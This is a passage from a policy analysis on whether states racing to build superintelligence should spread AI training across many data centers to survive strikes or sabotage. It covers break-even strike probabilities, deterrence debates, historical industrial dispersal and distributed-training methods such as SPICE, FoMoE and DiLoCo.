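| 90 days | Dispersed, 5% slowdown | 85 days ahead | 77 days ahead |
| 90 days | Dispersed, 26% slowdown | 64 days ahead | 55 days ahead |
| 200 days | One campus | 200 days ahead | 20 days ahead |
| 200 days | Dispersed, 26% slowdown | 174 days ahead | 165 days ahead |

With a 26% slowdown, dispersal improves the state's chance of finishing first if its lead is between about 35 and 180 days. With such a lead, the state can still finish first after the slowdown and a strike on a few sites, but not after losing a single campus that holds all its training. If finishing first is all that matters, dispersal is the better choice within this range, however small the chance of a strike. With a lead of less than 26 days, the state should keep the single campus unless a strike is certain. If the slowdown is only 5%, a lead of about 13 days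 is enough for dispersal to improve the chance of finishing first.

Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically make a state supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If so, a 10-day lead is worth little, and a state that has one might reasonably minimize its expected delay rather than maximize its chance of finishing first.

A state could also decide how large a lead it needs and give up only the days beyond that. If it is 90 days ahead and needs to finish at least 60 days ahead, a 5% slowdown would leave it with enough of a lead even if it then lost three sites. With a 26% slowdown, it would finish 64 days ahead without a strike but only 55 days ahead after one.

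Economic models of contests also suggest that leaders and followers should treat risk differently. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two competitors who choose how much risk to take without changing their average progress. In this model, patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) allowed a gamble to change average progress as well. Each competitor can advance at a steady rate or take a gamble that may speed it up or set it back. Only the current leader can win, and it may win at any moment. The follower always gambles, however poor the odds, until it is so far behind that it gives up. The leader plays safe if the gamble is no faster on average. Even if the gamble is slightly faster, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to giving up.

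A single campus is the riskier layout because it is usually faster but occasionally much slower. By Liu's reasoning, a leader might disperse even if this made its run slightly slower on average, while a follower might keep a single campus even if the risk of strikes made its run slower on average.

The comparison is less useful for a state with a narrow lead. Liu's leader risks little by playing safe because it can start gambling as soon as the follower catches up, but a state that has spread its chips across 23 sites cannot quickly gather them on one campus. The random progress in Liu's model also differs from a strike, which is a rare and very large loss.

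There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

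This is weak evidence about governments. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. When they controlled for other influences, the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant, and only if they also accounted for each player's first choice.

### Errors that change the answer

Several mistakes can reverse the result of these calculations. Each example below starts from a 26% slowdown on a 100-day run and a *D* of 365 days, which give a break-even probability of 7.1%.

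Counting a penalty twice overstates the loss from dispersal. Extending a run by 26 days and waiting 52 days for more chips are two ways to make up the same loss, so adding them gives an inflated total of 78 days and a break-even probability of 21%. Multiplying the penalties of 1.26 and 1.5 also double-counts, because both are estimates from the same experiments. A 5% slowdown from waiting and a quality penalty of 1.26 are separate losses, so they should be combined. Together they lengthen the run by 32% and raise the break-even probability to 8.8%.

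Penalties measured in very small models can also make dispersal look less efficient than it is. Charles and colleagues' results with eight replicas of a 35-million-parameter model imply a penalty of about 2.2 and a break-even probability of 34%. Their results at 2.4 billion parameters give the 7.1% figure.

Extrapolating to larger models can lead to an error in either direction. Besides their separate curves for each number of replicas, Charles and colleagues fitted a single formula for all of them:

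*L* = 19.226 *N*^(−0.0985) *M*^(0.0116)

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *M* the number of replicas. The two methods predicted the loss about equally well when the researchers tested them on their 2.4-billion-parameter models. But they give opposite answers for a model with 100 billion parameters. According to the separate curves, eight replicas would need about 15% less computation than a single DiLoCo replica to reach the same loss, so dispersal would pay even with no risk of attack. According to the single formula, they would need about 63% more, and the break-even probability would be 17%.

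A dispersed run takes longer, so it is exposed to strikes for longer, and ignoring this underestimates the expected delay. If the daily risk is constant and the chance of a strike is 10% over 100 days, the chance over 126 days is 12.4%. If a strike destroys three of 23 sites, the extra risk adds only about a quarter of a day to the expected delay. If one attack could stop every site for 180 days, the extra risk would add more than four days.

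Treating the strike probability as known makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the true probability could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Dispersal would then save between 7 and 73 days on average but slow training by 26, so whether to disperse would depend on which probability the analyst picked.

The probability of a deliberate attack is especially hard to estimate. In *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) dispute the idea that analysts can assess attacks the way they assess natural hazards. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.) In a follow-up, Brown and Cox (2011) point out that an estimate can make itself wrong if the adversary uses it to decide where to strike. For example, a state that thinks an attack unlikely might build a single undefended campus, which would make an attack more tempting. Brown and Cox add that experts' predictions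 of what other nations will do, expressed as probabilities, tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

A state can limit this problem by calculating the break-even probability first, then asking whether the real risk is clearly higher or lower. With a 5% slowdown and a *D* of 365 days, it only has to judge whether the chance of a strike is above 1.4%, and a rough estimate may be enough. With a 26% slowdown and a *D* of 60 days, the threshold rises to 43%. If the state's estimates range from 20% to 60%, it cannot decide from the formula and would do better to look for a faster way to disperse or a quicker way to replace a lost campus.

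## Whether a racing state would accept the cost, and how its rival would respond

A racing state that feared physical attack would probably accept a 5% slowdown, Epoch AI's upper limit for sites on fast dedicated fiber. It would probably refuse a 26% slowdown unless it was several months ahead and thought an attack likely. Dispersal could persuade the rival not to attack, push it to attack sooner, or shift its focus to targets that dispersal does not protect.

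### The case for accepting the cost

Dispersal makes sense if an attack is plausible, if spreading out the sites would reduce the damage, and if the state can tolerate the lost time.

Data centers are already military targets. A month after the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's facilities, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 major technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. American analysts are also discussing attacks on China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, urges the government to plan for strikes on Chinese data centers. He also calls such strikes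 the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

None of this shows that an attack on American or Chinese soil is likely. Amazon's damaged data centers were in small countries close to Iran. The Modern War Institute expects most data centers serving the United States and China to be inside their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Burdette and Demelash also judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms.

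Even a low probability of a strike may justify dispersal. If losing a campus would delay a project 173 days longer than losing three of 23 sites, a 5% slowdown is worth accepting when the chance of a strike is above 2.9%. A planner could think war unlikely and still put the risk that high. A 26% slowdown is worth accepting only if the chance is above 15%, which is harder to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion.

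The claim that dispersal would blunt an attack has better support. Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That count covers a country's whole AI industry. A single training run might use only 10 or 20 sites, so a rival might still be able to cripple it with conventional weapons, though this would take a much larger attack than hitting one campus.

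Dispersal slows every training run, so whether a state can accept the delay depends on how many runs it expects to make. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes China as about six months behind the United States. Suppose a state with a 180-day lead disperses its training and its rival does not, and both train models one after another in runs that would take 100 days on a single campus. A 5% slowdown would use up the lead after 36 runs, or about ten years, and a 26% slowdown would do so after seven runs, or less than two and a half years. The example exaggerates the effect to the extent that research, testing and construction also limit the pace of progress.

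Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* infers from AI companies' push for giant data centers that dispersing training must make it substantially less efficient. The companies know more about their own systems than outsiders can, but their choice shows only that giant data centers are better for business. They may give little weight to the risk of an attack.

### The case for a single campus

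The opposing argument is that nobody would dare strike a nuclear power, that the fastest state will win the race, and that the threat of retaliation protects a project better than dispersal.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure even if China seeks dominance in AI. An attacker would be taking a grave risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads, so it might mistake a limited strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

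These dangers make open strikes less likely but do much less to prevent covert sabotage. If criminals cut the power lines to a campus, the government might not discover who hired them for months, if ever.

The Pentagon put speed first in the AI strategy it adopted in January 2026, which holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. However, that strategy is about military use of AI. The article also quotes a specialist who thinks a three-month gap between models could quickly disappear if the other side were better at using AI. CNAS likewise argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side gains an absolute advantage.

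The argument for a single campus is hard to make consistent. If a lead of a few weeks decides the race, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack despite the danger. If a few weeks matter little, the rival has less reason to attack, but the state also loses little by dispersing. The argument for dispersal has a similar problem, because it requires a race important enough to provoke an attack but slow enough to leave time for protection. A 5% slowdown largely avoids the problem because it adds only five days to each 100-day run. A 26% slowdown adds a few weeks, so the state has to decide how much that delay matters.

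Retaliation has the advantage of not slowing training. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its data centers and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a regime of mutual sabotage without clear rules.

But a threat to retaliate works only if the rival believes it. A rival might doubt that the United States would risk nuclear war over one damaged campus, especially if nobody had died. If the threat failed, punishing the attacker would not bring back the chips. Dispersal would help, because an attack large enough to cripple many sites would also make retaliation believable. Mazarr's proposal combines dispersed, defended AI sites with a guaranteed ability to retaliate.

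### Leaders, followers and states with weaker chips

A state that leads by several months has the strongest reason to disperse, because it has an advantage to protect and enough time to absorb the slower training. The United States also has an unusual range of sites, because its largest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the same construction weakens the case for dispersal, because with so many chips being installed elsewhere, the government could replace a lost campus sooner.

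A close follower can't spare the time so easily. Even a few weeks' delay could leave it too far behind to catch up, and in Liu's model of contests, a competitor in this position takes risks to move faster. The follower might also assume that the leader is the more likely target.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If they are right, the follower faces its greatest danger just before it catches up, when the leader may have new weapons and a reason to use them. Stokes asks the United States to plan for strikes on China, which would also be an attack by the leader on a follower. A follower therefore has good reason to prepare for dispersal even if it trains on one campus for now.

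A follower might also catch up by stealing a model instead of doing a large training run of its own. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, given the state of security in 2025. A state that relies on theft still needs chips to run and improve the stolen model, but it loses less if an attack interrupts its own training.

The choice of method matters even more for a state with fewer advanced chips. China is the obvious example, although its government is trying to close the gap. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a $295 billion Chinese spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

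A state with a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, training the same model over the same network, would need 14.4 seconds per step instead of 4.8 and 300 days for the run instead of 100. The exchanges would still add at most about 5 days, which is now a slowdown of less than 2%. If the state has to synchronize rarely and needs 26% more computation, it loses 78 days. It can't easily buy more chips to make up the difference, and it would struggle to replace a campus after an attack. A state short of chips therefore has good reason to spend heavily on fiber, which is cheap compared with the computing time it saves.

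### Why companies may not protect themselves enough

In the United States, private companies decide where to build most data centers, and their interests differ from the government's. If an attack destroyed a leading company's campus, the company would lose its investment and some of its customers. The country could also lose its lead over a rival, but that loss would not appear in the company's accounts.

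Suppose, for illustration, that dispersal costs a company $10 billion, and that in an attack it would save the company $100 billion and the rest of the country $400 billion. The company gains from dispersal only if the chance of an attack is above 10%, while the country as a whole gains if the chance is above 2%. At 5%, the company would sensibly keep its single campus, leaving the country worse off. The gap between the two thresholds would be larger if the company expected the government to compensate it after an attack.

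A company that slows its training by 5% to disperse it may also lose customers to an American competitor, long before any foreign attack. If a rule required every leading American developer to disperse its training, none would lose ground to the others, though all might lose some to foreign companies.

Current construction plans suggest that companies give little weight to the danger. Modern War Institute lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a proposed campus in Utah with its own 9-gigawatt power station. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that operators are building at an unprecedented rate and mostly have no duty to report security incidents. The lack of a reporting duty makes it harder for the government to judge the risk.

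Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, want governments to prioritize geographic dispersion and treat data centers as critical infrastructure. Brookings warns that the locations chosen today may become costly or impossible to change. A government could pay for the long-distance fiber, or offer faster permits to companies that build at several separate sites. Either would probably cost less than persuading a company to abandon a finished campus.

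### What governments have paid to disperse factories

Governments have dispersed important industries before, sometimes at great expense. Their experience shows what they will accept when they fear an attack, but it's a poor guide to how much dispersal would slow AI training.

Germany dispersed its aircraft industry in 1944, after Allied bombers concentrated on its main factories in February. A special staff moved production into many smaller plants and into tunnels, where the government forced concentration camp prisoners to work in deadly conditions. Moving the machinery interrupted production, and the scattered plants needed more managers and transport. Even so, Germany built more fighters each month until the autumn. The Allies then did great damage by attacking the railways that carried parts between the plants, while attacks on fuel supplies grounded many finished aircraft.

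The German government had little choice by then because its factories were already under attack, whereas China dispersed its industry only out of fear of war. From 1964, Mao Zedong's government, fearing an attack by the United States and later by the Soviet Union, put much of the country's industrial investment into the Third Front, a program to build factories, mines and railways deep in the interior. Planners chose remote mountain sites and kept related factories apart, so some plants were far from their suppliers and didn't get roads and power for years. In the 1980s, the government closed, merged or moved many of them.

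No attack came, and nobody can tell whether China's dispersal of industry under the Third Front helped to prevent one. The program shows that a government can accept years of lower efficiency for protection it may never need. But China was not then in a close technological race, in which a delay of months might have decided the result.

The United States tried a much milder policy in 1951, when the Truman administration began using tax advantages, loans and government contracts to encourage companies to build new defense plants away from crowded industrial areas. It did not force existing factories to move. Politicians from older industrial regions feared losing jobs, so the government emphasized moves within the same region. The effect was modest, and the hydrogen bomb soon made separations of a few miles look inadequate. Companies today would probably respond similarly, accepting subsidies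 for new sites but resisting orders to leave old ones.

An AI project is easier to disperse than a factory in some ways. A German plant might make only wings or engines, so losing one could halt work at others. In data-parallel training, however, each site keeps a complete copy of the model. The state can copy that model to a new site in hours, whereas moving a factory's machines takes weeks or months.

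In other ways, an AI project is harder to disperse. A factory can stockpile parts and keep working when deliveries are late, but training sites that average their gradients at every step must exchange data every few seconds. Lost efficiency could also matter more, because a state that finishes a decisive training run 10% later might lose the race, while a country that builds 10% fewer aircraft still has the rest.

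### How a rival might respond

The best result for the dispersing state is that its rival decides not to attack, either because the strike would have to be so large or because it might not delay the project and so isn't worth the risk. One of Wildeford and Delaney's main objections to MAIM is that a strike might not succeed, and they note that dispersed training would add to this uncertainty.

The rival might attack before the dispersed sites are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a project to bury data centers would invite sabotage during construction, and a project to disperse training could do the same.

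Suppose a rival can destroy three sites and thinks a strike is worth the danger only if it delays the project by at least 60 days. The project has 50 days of work left, split equally among its sites, and the state can't replace any site it loses.

| Sites in operation | Delay from losing three | Would the rival strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Run stops | Yes |
| 4 | 150 days | Yes |
| 5 | 75 days | Yes |
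| 6 | 50 days | No |
| 10 | 21 days | No |
| 23 | 7.5 days | No |

Until the sixth site opens, the rival has a reason to strike, and it knows that a strike will become less useful the longer it waits. The state could shorten this dangerous period by building several sites at once and opening them together. It could also delay its most alarming training run until the sites were ready, although that would slow its progress.

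Dispersal is less provocative than a bunker because companies already use several sites to get enough electricity. A rival that sees ten ordinary data centers has no clear sign that the government is preparing for an attack. A dedicated network that carries petabits of data between them would look more suspicious.

If the rival decides against missiles, it could turn to other targets:

- **Chip supply.** *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and that moving this work to the United States would take years. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese export controls on critical minerals have already delayed American data centers and raised their costs.
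- **Software and components.** *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry hidden Chinese sabotage tools into the data centers. If every site uses the same parts, dispersal does not help.
- **Researchers.** Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers. Spreading chips across a country does not protect a research team that works in one city.
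- **The model itself.** A rival that steals the weights leaves the project running but removes much of its lead. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM describes theft as arguably another form of sabotage.

Some of these alternatives are slower than a missile strike. New export controls, for example, would do little to stop a run whose chips are already in place. Others are less dangerous for the attacker, so a rival might have preferred them even if the training were not dispersed. In that case, a state that spends all its security budget on dispersal would have protected itself against one of the less likely forms of attack.

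The rival could also disperse its own training. If it accepted the same slowdown, the 26% penalty would no longer reduce the leader's advantage. But each government would have to trust that the other had really accepted the slowdown, and a leader that dispersed first would lose time until its rival followed.

### Whether dispersal would make the rivalry more stable

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare protected AI projects with the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A country that can block its rival's missiles might feel safe enough to attack first, so each side's defenses can make the other less secure. Similarly, a state whose AI project could survive sabotage might feel free to make a bid for dominance.

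Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. Governments would watch each other's AI projects with great suspicion and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects hard to attack.

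Whether a dispersed AI project is more like nuclear submarines or missile defense depends on the kind of race. Nuclear submarines help keep the peace because they are hard to destroy and do not change the balance of power while unused. A dispersed AI project is also hard to destroy, but it may change the balance when it finishes. If finishing first enabled one state to disarm everyone else, protecting the project would resemble missile defense, and rivals would be right to fear it. If several states progressed gradually at about the same pace, protection would mostly remove a reason to attack.

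Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state which protects its project despite repeated warnings would confirm that its intentions were hostile. They also worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This is a serious objection to dispersal, because a rival without limited options could be left to choose between surrender and a very large attack. But the objection depends on the rival being sure it will lose everything if it waits, and states have rarely been that sure about a new technology.

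Other critics doubt that MAIM restrains anyone. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress has no clear threshold that would justify an attack, so a state could advance in small steps without provoking one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with ambiguous thresholds, and that fully automated AI research would be a clear enough threshold. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

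That reply does not cover a project that sabotage can no longer stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the cost of protection would slow the project, because a state that spent heavily on defense would have less left for research. This argument is strong for underground data centers and for a training method that needs 26% more computation, but much weaker for a network that adds 5% to training time and less than 2% to the project's cost. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a rich state could escape much of the threat of physical attack without losing much speed, and MAIM would then have to rely on cyberattacks and pressure on chip supplies.

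Dispersal could also make it harder for rivals to judge how far a project has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM depends on whether states can see each other's progress. Satellites can count data centers, but they can't show whether 20 sites are training one powerful model or running thousands of ordinary services. A nervous government might assume the sites are training a powerful model. The two sides could reduce this danger by letting inspectors check what large sites are doing, without agreeing to keep those sites vulnerable.

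The MAIM defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests a stricter solution, in which states that value stability agree to keep their computing centralized. Such an agreement would be hard to reach while companies need many sites to get enough electricity. It would also require each government to trust its rival not to attack the few large sites that remained.

Governments therefore have to decide what they want before they can judge dispersal. Delaney recommends investment in dispersed training for those who would rather see the United States race ahead, and remote, easily sabotaged data centers for those who prefer MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry resilient so that the country can avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first. A government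 with that aim could accept a larger slowdown than one that cared only about winning.

The timing of dispersal may matter as much as its goal. If both sides spread out their data centers over several years, while neither is close to a decisive advantage, each has less to gain from a sudden attack and little reason to panic. But if a leader starts to disperse only when it is about to automate AI research, its rival may believe that the last chance to stop the leader is disappearing.

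## How faster links, better algorithms and new training methods change the balance

Three things determine how much dispersal slows a project: how long the chips wait for the network, how much worse the finished model is, and how much of the work needs constant communication between sites. New networks and research in 2025 and 2026 changed all three, mostly in favor of dispersal. But some of these advances would also help a state recover from the loss of a single campus, so the break-even strike probability falls more slowly than the slowdown does, and can even rise.

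### Networks within one area and between regions

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which the company described in autumn 2026, shows how easily one training run can now use several buildings in the same area. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in both conventional data centers and quickly erected structures. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the buildings work as a single machine and that Meta plans to expand it to about 1 million GPUs. Meta has already trained its Muse models there. Although the cluster spans several buildings, an attacker would still have only one location to target.

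The cloud company WhiteFiber sells access to a cluster that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of fiber (Lagonsin, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, 2026). *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage, gives the bandwidth as 136 terabits per second and the round trip as 0.9 milliseconds, nearly all of which is the time light takes to cover the distance. Like Amazon's availability zones in the Gulf, the two sites are too close together to add much protection against an attack.

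Microsoft has gone further toward linking distant regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that the company's AI network supported up to 400 terabits per second and allowed large training jobs to run across several regions. A leading model trained on the network would be stronger evidence than this description of what it can do. Google's public test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions used a model with only 12 billion parameters.

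Suppliers expect demand for longer links. In June 2026, the chip company Marvell described optical equipment for joining data centers thousands of kilometers apart, with samples due later that year (Shilov, 2026, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*). By November, Google and Cisco were also working on networks between regions, because power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

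The table illustrates how much exchanging gradients at every step would lengthen training at the bandwidths WhiteFiber and Microsoft give. It assumes that one run could use the whole capacity in each direction, that each gradient value takes 16 bits, and that chips sit idle during the exchange. It leaves out the signals' travel time.

| Model | Computing time per step | At 136 terabits per second | At 400 terabits per second |
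|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 seconds | 0.6% longer | 0.2% longer |
| 72 trillion parameters (Epoch AI's design) | 4.8 seconds | 176% longer | 60% longer |

Existing networks could therefore keep distant sites synchronized to train a model of about the current size. A state that wanted to train at roughly the scale of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would still have to build a much bigger network.

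Hardware has also become more reliable, which weakens one argument for splitting a run into independent replicas. Meta's engineers earlier expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or one per 30,000 GPU hours. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU hours while training Muse Wonder, and one per 54,000 after later fixes. At the latest rate, a run on the 3.7 million GPUs in Epoch AI's design would be interrupted about every 53 seconds instead of every 29. In Google's simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo, eight replicas stop being faster than one elastic run once the quality penalty reaches a certain level, and a change of that size lowers this level from about 1.5 to 1.36.

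### Smaller messages to more partners

A state without such links needs algorithms that send less data. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exchange among all replicas with direct messages between pairs of them. After each training step, a replica sends the new values of the roughly 3% of its parameters with the largest accumulated changes to a set of partners, which changes at random after every step. It stores the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round's, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

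The number of partners each replica has strongly affects how much the loss rises as replicas are added. The researchers trained a 134-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens, keeping the total batch fixed at about 2 million tokens. Going from 8 replicas to 128 raised the loss by 10.3% when each replica had four partners, but by only 1.3% when each exchanged with half of all the others.

More partners also mean more traffic, and the saving disappears with 128 replicas. The table compares SPICE with data parallelism. Its last two columns give the number of values each replica sends per step, as a multiple of the model's parameter count.

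| Replicas | Partners | Loss above data parallelism | Values sent with SPICE | Values sent with data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 128 | 64 | 1.9% | 2 | 1.98 |

SPICE must also send the position of each value, so with 128 replicas it would use more bandwidth than data parallelism. That is a problem for volunteers with a hundred home computers, but less so for a state with 10 or 20 sites.

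In a larger model, with 551 million parameters and 32 replicas, the loss was 2.7% higher than with data parallelism, three times the gap in the small model. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, the compute-equivalent penalty is about 1.7. Belilovsky and colleagues' results for 32 replicas of a similar model implied a penalty of 2.9, but their replicas synchronized only every 30 steps, whereas those in SPICE communicate after every step. For a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters and eight replicas, the loss was only 0.25% higher than with data parallelism, which implies a penalty of about 1.05.

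Cagnasso and colleagues measured quality by simulating many replicas on a few GPUs. They measured speed separately, on eight GPUs in a single machine with artificial limits on bandwidth and no added delay. Because SPICE replicas exchange data at every step, the delay between distant sites would slow them more than this test can show.

The speed tests are more informative about damaged networks. The researchers divided the eight replicas into three groups and cut the bandwidth between the two larger groups for five minutes. At 500 megabits per second, data parallelism lost more than two-thirds of its throughput, while SPICE kept most of it. At 100 megabits per second, data parallelism completed few updates, while SPICE kept about two-thirds of its throughput. SPICE kept 86% when each replica stopped waiting at a deadline and used the messages that had arrived, on average 2.5 of the four it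 expected. A state whose fiber was attacked could use this deadline rule to keep training while engineers repaired it.

### Two runs across continents

The AI company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, a greater distance than any state would need within its own borders. The link between the sites ran at 25 gigabits per second. A full 16-bit gradient would take about 20 seconds to cross it, so exchanging one at every step could double the length of a run with 20-second steps.

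The company reports that the dispersed run ended with about 1% fewer bits per byte than standard training with the same computation. Fewer bits per byte means that a model predicts text better. If loss falls with computation as it did in Charles and colleagues' experiments, standard training would have needed about 23% more computation to match this result.

Distance can't have caused the improvement, so it must have come from the training method or its settings, which a single campus could also use. Two sites are also the easiest case. In Charles and colleagues' largest models, training with two replicas matched data parallelism, but training with four did not. The Core Automation run is good evidence that distance and a low-bandwidth link need not harm a fairly large model, but it does not show what would happen with eight or 23 sites. The comparison was also made at equal computation,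 so it leaves out any time the chips spent waiting.

A run on public supercomputers went much worse. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on machines in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. They used a version of DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. After 20,000 steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. The gap in loss is about 6%, which would be a penalty of about 3.5 under the same conversion.

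A government should not use that figure in its calculations. Raising the learning rate improved the single-site result from 28.2 to 24.5, a gain about two-thirds as large as the loss from dispersal, so the original settings were far from ideal. The three machines also did not train together throughout. Two ran jointly and then dropped out, and the third carried on alone. A separate run that kept to two sites did no better than 37.5.

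The study is more useful on the practical difficulties. When sites with different chips received equal work, the faster one sat idle for 75% of each round. Giving it five times as much work per step cut the idle time to 8%. Saving and exchanging the weights took about 110 seconds however many steps came between exchanges:

| Steps between exchanges | Share of time lost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% |
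| 2,000 | 3.1% |

Both replicas in this timing test ran on the Finnish machine, so the software caused the delay, not distance. A project that planned for dispersal could shorten that delay considerably.

Palanciyan and colleagues also worked on keeping track of the training data, which a state would need to do after a strike. A coordinator lent each site a small block of text at a time and took it back if the site stopped responding. Sites left four times in a run of almost 24 hours. The coordinator reclaimed 1.2% of the blocks, and no text was lost or used twice. If each site had been assigned a fixed third of the data, a crash would have removed everything that site had not yet used. However, the coordinator ran on one virtual machine, and a state would want copies of it elsewhere.

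### Sites that hold only part of the model

*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces traffic between sites that jointly train a mixture-of-experts model. Chips training such a model normally send each token's intermediate results to whichever experts should process it, in both the forward and backward passes, so developers keep the experts in one data center. DiLoCo avoids sending those results between sites by giving each site a full replica, but the sites must then exchange every expert's weights. In FoMoE, each site holds and trains only some of the experts, and exchanges their weights only with other sites that hold them. If a token needs an expert the site doesn't hold, the site skips that part of the calculation.

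Suppose eight sites train a model with 60% of its parameters in experts, and each expert is stored at four of the sites. Each site then stores half the experts and sends about a third less data per exchange than if it stored them all. In experiments, Sani and colleagues cut communication by up to 1.42 times compared with other efficient methods and 45 times compared with data parallelism, without raising perplexity. Skipping tokens made training up to 1.4 times faster. The sites in these tests had identical hardware and steady links, and the savings for models with about 100 billion parameters come from calculations, not training runs.

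The method gives up some of the survivability that a state fearing attack wants from dispersal. If each expert were at only one of 23 sites, a strike on three sites would destroy the working copies of 13% of the experts. With two randomly chosen sites per expert, the expected loss is 1.2%, and with three it is less than 0.1%. Backups could restore the missing experts, but the surviving sites would need room for them. A state could keep most of the savings by placing each expert at three or four sites.

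### Work that needs little communication

Developers now spend much of their computation on work that doesn't require sites to exchange gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Only the trainer computes gradients. The chips that generate attempts need a recent copy of the weights and send back text and a few numbers.

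In 2025 Prime Intellect used this division of labor for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors in many places generated attempts on their own GPUs, while a separate group of chips updated the weights and sent out new versions. Until a new version arrived, contributors kept working with slightly outdated weights, which reinforcement learning can tolerate if the delay is short.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 80 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the trainer sent new weights once an hour, the link would be in use about 2% of the time. Data parallelism would have to send 16 terabits about every 20 seconds, which requires a continuous rate of at least 800 gigabits per second.

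Synthetic data requires even less bandwidth between sites. A model at one site can generate training text for another, and the sites don't have to exchange weights until the next version is ready. At 4 bytes per token, all 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's design could cross a link of 7.4 gigabits per second in 100 days. Exchanging gradients in that design requires a network of 6 petabits per second, about 800,000 times as much.

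Reinforcement learning also seems to tolerate failures better. Meta achieved a goodput of over 90% in its reinforcement learning runs for Muse Wonder, compared with over 85% in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. A likely reason is that a machine that is only generating attempts can fail without stopping the others. Both stages took place at New Albany, so the figures don't show how distance affects goodput.

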